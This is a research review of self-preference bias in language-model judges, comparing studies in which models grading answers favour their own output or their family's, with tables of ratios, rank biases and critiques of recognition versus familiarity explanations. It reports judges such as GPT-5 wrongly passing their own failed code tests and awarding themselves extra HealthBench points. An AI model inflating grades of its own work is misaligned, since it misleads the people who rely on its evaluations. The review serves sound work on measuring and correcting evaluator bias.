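In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) showed judges one answer and one criterion, such as "no commas", and asked whether the answer met it. With no rival answer in the prompt, answer order could not affect the decision.

Twelve models from five families graded one another and themselves on three benchmarks. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the judges predicted whether a program would pass each of 5,685 tests. HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria. Many of these criteria are matters of opinion, so the majority vote of five judges served as the reference verdict.

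The measure uses only failures, cases in which the answer did not meet the criterion:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes.

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The last two columns give the percentages behind the LiveCodeBench ratio.

| Judge | IFEval ratio | HealthBench ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | Passes own failed tests | Passes others' failed tests |
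|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 59.7 | 61.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 52.3 | 50.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.17 | 79.2 | 67.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.71 | 1.34 | 77.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.06 | 0.96 | 2.21 | 28.8 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 1.12 | 0.83 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
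| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 1.00 | 5.97 | 19.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.54 | 20.15 | 38.0 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 38.0 | 22.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.78 | 29.7 | 16.6 |

The ratio is higher for the strongest model in a family than for the weakest in 10 of 15 comparisons, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. OpenAI's is the only family where the ratio rises on all three benchmarks. Qwen3's ratio on code falls from 2.21 at 4 billion parameters to 0.83 at 235 billion.

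GPT-5's ratio is 20 because it wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests (38%) that its own programs had failed, but only about 2% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed. Dividing by such a small number makes the ratio very large. GPT-5 also has the largest gap in percentage points, at 36. Llama 4 Maverick is second at 20, ahead of gpt-oss-120B at 17, although Maverick's ratio is only 1.34. Across the twelve judges, the gap in points has a correlation of about 0.39 with the share of tests that the judge's own programs pass. Without GPT-5, the correlation drops to about 0.11.

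Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's errors were simply harder to spot. They grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three groups and was zero in the group that was easiest to grade. They then kept only the tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program as the other model's.

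These checks make it unlikely that difficulty explains the whole effect, but there are few independent cases. The 5,685 tests belong to 177 problems, about 32 for each. A program based on a misreading of its problem can fail dozens of tests at once, and a judge that makes the same mistake will mark them all as passed. The published intervals are calculated as if every test were independent, so they are probably too narrow. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio is based on seven wrong passes out of 32 failures, and its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53.

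On HealthBench, self-preference changed the models' final scores. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 more points out of 100 than its usual leniency would explain. Gemma 3 4B, the smallest Gemma judge, gave itself the largest bonus, 10.9 points.

The HealthBench trend also depends on which models a judge's own answers are compared with. When Pombal and colleagues used only unrelated models of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, while Gemma 3 4B's rose from 1.16 to 1.35. After this matching, the weakest model has a higher ratio than the strongest in all five families except OpenAI's, though the two are almost equal for Qwen3. Roytburg and colleagues similarly found that closer matching shrank the excess of the strongest judges on other tasks.

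Another analysis seems to support growth in self-preference. The researchers formed all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges and found that committees with more accurate members had higher average ratios. But every committee draws on the same twelve judges, and GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code dominates the average of any committee that includes it.

### Ranking answers to doctors' questions

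Of the three studies, Ansari and colleagues' tested the newest models, and its design controls for preferences that the judges share. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model ranked all eight answers to each question, unlabelled and in random order. A judge's rank bias is how many places higher it ranked its own answer than the other seven judges did on average. If all the judges favour a certain style, the other seven also rank answers in that style higher, so the shared preference cancels out.

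All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The table lists the judges in order of the quality of their own answers, best first. The largest possible bias, calculated from the published figures, is how far a judge could have raised its own answer before reaching first place. The last column comes from a second experiment with 200 simulated consultations.

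| Judge | Average rank from all judges | Rank bias | Largest possible bias | Rank bias, consultations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 | 2.65 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 | 3.08 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 3.67 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 | 3.47 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 | 3.71 | 0.76 |
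| Qwen3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 5.61 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 6.03 | 0.22 |

The researchers chose a higher-capability and a mid-tier model from each developer. The higher-capability model has the larger bias in three of the four pairs, with Google as the exception. But the judges ranked the answers of two mid-tier models, OpenAI's Terra and Google's Gemini Flash, above those of their higher-capability counterparts, Sol and Gemini Pro. If the stronger model in each pair is instead the one with the better answers, it still has the larger bias in three of the four pairs, but the exception is OpenAI.

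In the data from Ansari and colleagues, the rank correlation between bias and answer quality is about 0.69 even with Opus included, so the data lean towards growth with capability more than they suggest. They conclude that the order of the biases does not follow answer quality, pointing to Opus, which wrote by far the best answers but has only the fourth-largest bias. However, Opus's bias could hardly have been larger, because the other judges already ranked its answers near second place on average and Opus ranked them first almost every time.

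Some of that correlation may not be bias. A fair judge that wrote the best answers can appear to favour itself only because its verdicts are more consistent than the average it is compared with, as in Zheng and colleagues' comparison with human votes.

The consultations show how a judge's bias changes as its own conversations get better or worse. Each model played the doctor, and the judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. Qwen3.5 122B fell from first place at two turns to last at eight, and its bias fell from 0.62 to 0.41. Opus's conversations improved, and its bias rose from 0.10 to 0.47. For seven of the eight judges, the judge's bias rose or fell with the ranking the other judges gave its conversations. This fits self-preference growing with answer quality, but a fair and steady judge would produce the same pattern.

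The judge's developer seems to matter at least as much. The two GPT-5.6 judges have the largest biases in both experiments, although neither wrote the best answers to the physicians' questions. Pombal and colleagues also found their highest ratios on code in OpenAI's two models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote answers about as good as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its bias was less than a quarter as large.

Measured self-preference also depends on whether it is calculated from the judges' rankings or their scores. When marking answers out of five, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own 0.75 points less than the other judges did, but it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. A judge that gives every answer a low score will appear not to favor its own, so the researchers rely on ranks. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so it is still unclear whether a judge that disagrees with the panel about its own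 answer is wrong.

### Which frontier models the studies cover

The most recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in these studies are the six that Ansari and colleagues tested: GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.7 Flash. All six results come from medical questions. The results for xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI come from Yang and colleagues, who tested older models such as Grok 4 Fast, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. None of the three papers includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, but Ansari and colleagues add results for new models to a public leaderboard.

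## Do stronger judges favour their own text because they recognise it?

A judge isn't told who wrote each answer, but a capable model may recognise its own. This suggests a two-step explanation for growth in self-preference. First, as models become more capable, they get better at self-recognition, which means telling their own text from text by others. Second, recognising an answer as its own makes a judge favour it. If both steps are true, self-preference should grow with capability even when the answers are equally good. Each step needs its own evidence, because a large model could recognise its text and still judge it fairly, and a small model could favour its own style without recognising the text as its own.

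### Three models and their news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, made the original case that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. XSUM summaries are a single sentence, and CNN/DailyMail summaries are three or four short highlights. Both collections also contain summaries written by people.

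Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, the researchers asked it which summary it preferred and which it had written. They asked each question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so a model that guesses scores 50% on both questions. The table gives the scores as percentages.

| Judge | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
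|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67.2 | 70.5 | 74.7 | 91.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53.5 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.5 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the three models, has the highest score in every column. But the two weaker models often chose a summary based on its position. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, Llama 2 changed which one it preferred in 89% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and GPT-4 in 25%. Part of the gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 therefore comes from GPT-4 being less affected by the order.

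The study also didn't control for quality, so GPT-4's 91% may mostly reflect better summaries. Panickssery and colleagues argue indirectly against this. When two models each compare their own summaries with the other's, their self-preference scores add up to more than 100%, so on some articles both models must prefer their own. But this can happen without self-preference bias if one of the judges is guessing. Suppose GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama 2's 90% of the time and GPT-4 judges them fairly. If Llama 2 chooses by position, it gives its own summaries 50%, and the scores add up to 140% although neither judge is biased towards its own summaries.

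Panickssery and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 that found the opposite order, with GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 recognised its own short fables more accurately than GPT-4 did, and that GPT-4 scored below 50%. Koo and colleagues found that GPT-4 showed less self-preference than GPT-3.5 on question answering.

### Raising recognition by fine-tuning

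To test whether recognition causes preference, Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles, and then tested both recognition and preference on another 500. For comparison, they trained other copies on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as picking the longer summary. The table shows GPT-3.5's scores after training on CNN/DailyMail.

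| What GPT-3.5 learned to pick | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.5 | 58.2 | 48.1 | 43.1 |
| Its own summary (10 examples) | 64.9 | 62.7 | 58.7 | 48.7 |
| Its own summary (500 examples) | 76.4 | 78.7 | 95.9 | 97.0 |
| The more readable summary | 45.0 | 41.6 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
| The longer summary | 57.4 | 57.2 | 16.9 | 18.8 |
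| The summary with more vowels | 60.8 | 58.6 | 17.6 | 17.1 |
| Always the first summary | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

Recognition on CNN/DailyMail doubled to 96%, and preference rose from 43% to 97%. Both also rose on XSUM, which this copy had not trained on. Across the fine-tuned models, recognition and preference lay close to a straight line, and this is the paper's main result. (Llama 2 fits the account less well. The paper puts both models above 90% accuracy after training, but its table gives Llama 2 recognition scores of only 45% to 79% after 500 examples.)

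The researchers also considered whether the trained models preferred their own summaries because those summaries were better. This is unlikely, because judges chose the trained models' summaries over the original models' only 46% of the time.

The comparison tasks suggest a simpler explanation for the straight line. A copy trained only to pick the longer summary almost stopped claiming its own summaries (17%) and almost stopped preferring them (19%), presumably because GPT-3.5's highlights were shorter than most. Its training had included nothing about authorship. All the prompts had the same layout, with an article, two summaries and a request to answer "1" or "2", so a copy may have applied the rule it learned in training to whichever question came next. Recognition and preference would then move together because the model was giving the same answer to both questions, without either needing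 to cause the other. A shared answering rule would therefore also put the comparison tasks on the same line, a result that Panickssery and colleagues count as evidence for their hypothesis.

The untrained models' verdicts on individual pairs are also consistent with the same rule guiding both recognition and preference. On XSUM, Llama 2's confidence that it had written a summary had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its confidence in preferring it, although the model barely recognised its own work. The correlation was 0.41 for GPT-3.5, which was slightly better at recognition.

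Even without this problem, fine-tuning could show only that one change to a model's weights affects both behaviours, not why two models without that change differ. GPT-4 also writes better than GPT-3.5 and judges more consistently, and either difference could raise its preference for its own text whether or not it recognises that text. Panickssery and colleagues call their evidence initial and say that confirming the cause would take tools for tracing mechanisms inside a model.

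### GPT-4's inferior summaries

If GPT-4 favours its own summaries because it recognises them, it should choose its own bad summaries more often than equally bad ones by other models. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with their proxy control, which replaces the judge's losing summary with another model's losing summary. GPT-5 decided which summaries lost, using a prompt the researchers had first checked against a small set of human judgements.

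| Judge and collection | Chooses its own inferior summary (%) | Chooses others' inferior summaries (%) | Excess (points) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |
| GPT-3.5, CNN/DailyMail | 46.8 | 69.0 | −22.2 | 114 |
| GPT-3.5, XSUM | 50.0 | 69.8 | −19.8 | 173 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both favoured other models' inferior summaries over their own by about 20 points. This gap doesn't rise with capability, since GPT-4's is larger than GPT-3.5's on CNN/DailyMail but smaller on XSUM.

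The negative excess does not show that GPT-4 is biased against itself, because poorly matched summaries could also explain it. The proxies for GPT-4 were Llama 3.1 405B, Hermes 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3, all released more than a year after it, and their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's. GPT-3.5's proxies were also newer models. If GPT-5 leans towards the style of OpenAI's models, an OpenAI summary that still lost was probably weak. For the same reasons, the summaries offer no good evidence of a positive excess.

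### Telling the judge who wrote the answer

Labelling each text with its source makes it possible to test whether a judge favours text it is told is its own, without relying on the judge to recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues did this with summaries. On XSUM, GPT-4 chose its own summary 73% of the time with correct labels and 32% with swapped ones. On CNN/DailyMail, where its preference was much stronger, swapping the labels lowered the rate only from 94% to 89%. The swap lowered GPT-3.5's rate from 61% to 46% on XSUM and hardly affected Llama 2's on either dataset.

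A label that names the source can also affect judgments through the source's reputation, because any judge might favour a summary marked as GPT-4's. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by telling judges only that a text was their own or came from another language model. They tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

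They also removed writing style from the task by having every model choose story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, which described events, characters, settings and styles. Each of the ten models chose 30 sets of 20 elements. The models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. The models still made characteristic choices, and a simple classifier could identify which model had chosen a set 51% of the time, against 10% by chance.

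Without labels, the judges showed no general self-preference. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave significantly higher scores to their own sets, while Grok 4.3 and the smaller of two Qwen models gave significantly lower ones. The average bonus for a judge's own set was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and how harshly each judge scored, and left out two judges that gave nearly every set the same few scores.

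For the labelled test, they matched a judge's own sets with sets by others that it had scored about equally. The judge then scored every set under two labels, "own" and "other", one of which was false. Sets scored 0.43 points higher when labelled "own" than when labelled "other", regardless of who had made them. Actual authorship changed the score by only 0.02 points, indistinguishable from zero. The table shows how much each label changed a judge's scores from those it gave without labels.

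| Judge | "Own" label | "Other" label | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
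| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but the gap wasn't larger for stronger judges. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, had the largest gap, about twice that of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Chae and colleagues don't test whether the gap is related to model strength. The gaps are also hard to compare, because a judge that uses a narrow range of scores, as Llama 4 Maverick does, has less room to show a gap.

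The researchers repeated the test with 90 research proposals that the judges had written and a separate model had then rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale. It raised novelty and excitement scores but lowered feasibility scores, so the label doesn't simply make judges more generous.

These results support the second step when the prompt states who wrote the text, as it may when a model revises its own draft. Most benchmark prompts don't state it, and without labels the judges' own characteristic choices didn't affect their scores. Chae and colleagues suggest that the traces in these sets were too faint for the judges to recognise, but this is a conjecture because the experiment didn't measure recognition.

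### Disguising the author

Mahbub and Feng tried the opposite approach and made a judge's own text harder to recognise. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words, with each answer consisting of an option and a short reason for it. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, whether the judge claimed an answer as its own correlated at 0.63 with whether it preferred that answer.

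The researchers then had a separate model replace two words of the judge's reason with synonyms. The judges recognised their own text less often and chose the correct rival more often. Human raters found the original and edited versions of 500 answers equally good, so the edits hadn't visibly damaged the text. The judges also reacted much less to the same edits when comparing two other models' answers, so the synonyms affected something specific to how a judge treats its own text.

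It is less clear that this was recognition. The table gives the results for four extra judges, as percentages.

| Judge | Harmful rate: original | Harmful rate: synonyms | Recognition: original | Recognition: synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2 | 66.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 71.7 | 68.6 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 71.2 | 67.8 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

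Mistral Small almost never recognised its own answers, while gpt-oss-20B usually did, yet their harmful rates are nearly the same. The synonyms lowered Mistral Small's harmful rate more than any other judge's, although its recognition was already near zero. The figures don't show recognition growing with size either, since gpt-oss-20B did better than Kimi K2, a far larger model.

A test on code gives a similar result. Mahbub and Feng took failed programs written by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B and had another model restyle them without changing what they did. Each Llama model's accuracy as a judge then rose or stayed the same against every rival. In comparisons with Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.3 70B never recognised its own programs, even before the restyling, but its accuracy still rose from 67% to 83%. Recognition can't explain that rise if it is real, but it may be chance, because the percentages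 probably represent only about six programs.

Next, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected recognition and self-preference to fall further, but both rose. They conclude that when both answers have the same style, a judge prefers the one it agrees with.

This finding also makes the 0.63 correlation weaker evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it. If a model picks the answer it agrees with when asked which one it wrote, it will claim and prefer the same answers without recognising its own text. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Davidson and colleagues similarly found that the models they tested showed no consistent self-recognition and picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of where it came from.

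In a final experiment, Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasons, so that the judge saw its own option with the rival's reason and the rival's option with a reason the judge had written. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the rival's correct option, while the two smaller ones became less likely to. Mahbub and Feng take this as a sign that stronger models recognise their own writing better. But the larger judges probably also wrote better reasons than most of their rivals, and a fair judge would favour a well-argued option too.

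Roytburg and colleagues applied the proxy control to three of the five original judges. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B favoured their own wrong answers less than other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. Llama 4 Scout, the largest of the three, favoured its own by 6.5 points, and it did so against all four rivals. These results fit self-preference growing with size, but most of the difference between Scout and the smaller judges comes from how they treated other models' errors. Scout chose its own wrong answers 35% of the time, close to the smaller judges' 30% and 34%, but it chose other models' wrong answers only 29% of the time, compared with 37% and 41% for the smaller judges. Better judgement of other models' work, or weaker proxies for the strongest judge, would produce this pattern even if Scout did not recognise its own text.

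### Do larger models recognise their own text better?

Like the raw self-preference rate, recognition scores can rise simply because a model's answers improve, since a model may pick whichever answer is better as its own. This may explain some of GPT-4's success at recognising its own news summaries. However, GPT-4 found its summaries no easier to tell from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's, which counts against this explanation because Llama 2's were presumably the worst of the three.

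In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) avoided the problem by measuring models' predictions instead of asking them questions. They had models read answers to 20 prompts and measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of their predictions for each next word or word fragment. Each of five models had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's, so its predictions differed depending on whether it had written the text.

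This trace grew with size. The group of models with about 2 billion parameters showed almost no difference between a model's own text and text by others. The difference increased in the groups at about 8 and 30 billion, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. (A nat is a unit of entropy, and a choice between two equally likely words has 0.69 nats.) This is the clearest evidence for the first step, although each group contained only two or three models, most of them from 2024.

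Both size and training influence this trace. G. and Lindsey compared versions of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model from successive stages of training. The base model showed no difference between its own text and text by others. After the model had trained on example conversations, a difference appeared, but only when the text was in the model's own turn. Training on preferences extended the difference to text in the user's turn, which is where a judge normally finds the answers it compares. Two judges of the same size could therefore differ in this trace because they were trained differently.

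Lower entropy also doesn't mean that a model can identify who wrote a text. G. and Lindsey tested this ability separately in Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote the first few words of the model's answer for it, and when asked, the model could often report that this had happened. After the answer was complete, they altered what the model had stored about the user's question, and its report changed. The information responsible for the change lay outside the internal representations of entropy and surprise. The model therefore seems to use one mechanism to report authorship and another to adjust its confidence, so we can infer little about the authorship mechanism from evidence that the confidence mechanism grows with model size.

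Models do much worse when asked directly who wrote a text. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. The models then read one text at a time and either said whether they had written it or picked its author from a list of all ten.

When naming the author, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They named a GPT or Claude model in 94% of cases for the short texts and 98% for the long ones, although those models had written only 40% of the texts. Only four or five of the ten models ever named themselves. On the yes-or-no question, average accuracy was 82% for short texts and 72% for long ones, below the 90% a model would score by always answering no.

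That last comparison may understate the models' ability to recognise their own text. Suppose a model claims 40% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's. It has some ability to recognise its own text, because it claims that text twice as often, but its accuracy is only 76%. Some models also seem to have had trouble with the question itself. GPT-5 reasoned in one case that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain, and in another that GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model can fail in these ways even if its own text is familiar to it.

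Judges also usually see two answers side by side, which makes recognition easier. Panickssery and colleagues found that all three of their models were worse at recognising their own summaries when shown one summary instead of two. When shown only one, GPT-4 denied writing almost everything, including its own work. Bai and colleagues found that a highly capable model can still be unable to name itself as the author. They tested only large models on single texts, so their results don't show whether recognition improves with size.

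Smaller models can sometimes recognise their own text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work in which Llama 3 8B did so across a range of tasks after instruction training, while its base version did poorly. The paper also reports that Laine and colleagues found self-recognition in larger models on a harder test that involved continuing a text, and that success depended on both the prompt and the model.

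## Do judges favour text that resembles their own?

A judge could favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. On this account, judges favour familiar text, and a model's own text is the most familiar to it. Chae and colleagues describe it as still contested whether self-preference comes from familiarity or self-recognition.

If self-preference comes from recognition, a judge should favour only answers it identifies as its own. If it comes from familiarity, the judge should also favour answers by models that write similarly, such as models from the same family or models trained on its output.

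Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each next token (a word or word fragment), and

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in four, its perplexity on that text is 4. Higher probabilities give lower perplexity. Models mostly generate tokens to which they give high probabilities, so their own text tends to have low perplexity for them.

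### Judges and human voters

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the familiarity account on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers by unnamed models. Their eight judges had all written some of those answers. Their measure of bias is how often a judge agrees with people who preferred its answer, minus how often it agrees with people who preferred the rival's. In the terms used so far,

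bias = legitimate rate + harmful rate − 1.

A judge that votes at random scores zero, so this measure avoids the main flaw of the DBG score. GPT-4 had the highest bias, at 0.520. It agreed with 94.5% of the votes for its own answers but only 42.5% of the votes against them. Vicuna 13B and Koala 13B, two early open chat models, came next. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna 7B were closer to zero, and the other three judges slightly underrated their own answers.

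This ranking is only weak evidence that bias grows with size. Vicuna 13B was more biased than Vicuna 7B, but two of the three judges with negative scores have 12 billion parameters, almost as many as Vicuna 13B and Koala.

GPT-4's high score may also come from errors in the human votes. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, or 88%. Suppose its answer was really better in 94% of pairs and each vote had a 7% chance of being wrong. Just over half the votes against GPT-4 would then be mistakes, so a faultless judge would agree with only 46% of the votes against it, but with more than 99% of the votes for it. That judge's measured bias would be about 0.54, slightly more than GPT-4's. The same error rate would affect the score much less for a model that wins half its comparisons, so this measure can rise with answer quality even if every judge is fair.

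### Low perplexity wins, whoever wrote the text

For the perplexity test, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer in each group. Four of the six open judges (both Vicunas, Koala and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. So did several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which had no answers of their own in the data.

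Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For the same four judges, the results were similar in both groups at a given difference in perplexity. They conclude that the bias is essentially a preference for low perplexity, and that judges favour their own text because it has low perplexity for them.

This argument has two gaps. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the test leaves out the most biased judge. Also, oasst-pythia-12b slightly underrated its own answers, even though it favoured low-perplexity text and its own text had lower perplexity for it than other models' text. Those two conditions are therefore not enough to produce self-preference.

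Perplexity also leaves much of a judge's preference unexplained when answers are written in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, which corresponds to 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same perplexity difference, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

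To explain GPT-4's self-preference, Wataoka and colleagues suggest that an advanced model may judge close cases by the policies it follows when writing, rather than by perplexity. In their example, GPT-4 was asked to list blue items and first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 simply gave a list. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. A judge like this would favour any answer that followed the same policies, even if the wording had high perplexity for that judge.

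### What would have to grow with size

For familiarity to produce a trend, at least one of two quantities must grow. Let *g* be how much more surprising the judge finds the rival's answer than its own, measured as a difference in log perplexity. Let *w* be how strongly the judge responds to that difference. In a simple model, familiarity shifts the log-odds of choosing its own answer by

shift = *w* × *g*.

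If *w* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.2, a judge comparing two equally good answers chooses its own 52.5% of the time. If *g* rises to 0.7, it does so about 59% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that *g* grows. G. and Lindsey found that the gap in entropy between a model's own text and other text widened up to about 70 billion parameters. This evidence is indirect, because entropy measures a model's uncertainty before each token, while perplexity measures how improbable the actual token was under the model. But larger models also predict other models' text better, which could narrow the gap in perplexity.

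There is less evidence about *w*. Wataoka and colleagues plotted results for each judge but did not test whether the response to perplexity changes with model size. A judge that gets better at recognising quality may rely less on familiarity, so *w* might fall as *g* rises. The familiarity account is therefore compatible with growth, decline or no trend in self-preference.

### Judges that favour their relatives

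*Who Judges Matters* tests familiarity separately from self-preference, because no judge sees its own answers. Models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families answered 194 prompts, and one judge from each family compared the answers in both orders. For each family, the researchers measured how much more support its answers got from the judge of the same family than from the other three judges.

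All four families had a positive lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The more obvious measure compares the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16.0 points and the Yi judge had almost none, because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst. The lift, which corrects for answer quality, was 7.6 points for both. The correlation between a family's ability and its measured bias was 0.95 before the correction and −0.24 after it. Four families are too few to estimate a trend, but the reversal shows that differences in answer quality can make bias appear to grow with ability even when the judges are equally biased.

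The study also measured how predictable the first 400 characters of each answer were to each judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, equivalent to perplexities of about 2 and 4. The odds that a judge supported an answer were about 35% higher if the answer came from its own family, and about 12% higher after the researchers adjusted for predictability. In log-odds, predictability accounts for 61% of the family effect, and the rest remains statistically significant.

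The 61% figure is descriptive, as the paper says, and doesn't show that predictability causes that share of the preference. Sibling models trained on similar data will write alike and may also have learned the same standards for a good answer. Adjusting for predictability would then also remove some of the effect of those shared standards.

Newer judges also favour other models from their own family. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked the two answers from their own family higher than outside judges did, by about as much as they raised their own answer alone. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, self-preference fell by about 8%. Neither result suggests that these judges were singling out their own work. The evidence from Pombal and colleagues is more mixed, because their judges also favoured models from the same family, but self-preference was related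 to a judge's ability to identify its own output.

### A preference passed on through training data

A judge can also be related to models outside its family, because developers often train models on text that another company's model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and training separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged their students' answers against one another.

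The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. The researchers average this score over both judges. If the two students are equally good and each judge gives its own student a win rate of 62%, the score is 24%.

With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% when they were Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% when they were GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern. So the preference appeared only when Gemini was one of the teachers, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama already had similar preferences.

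For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judge was related to the student's teacher.

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| That model had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same family, same series (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8 |

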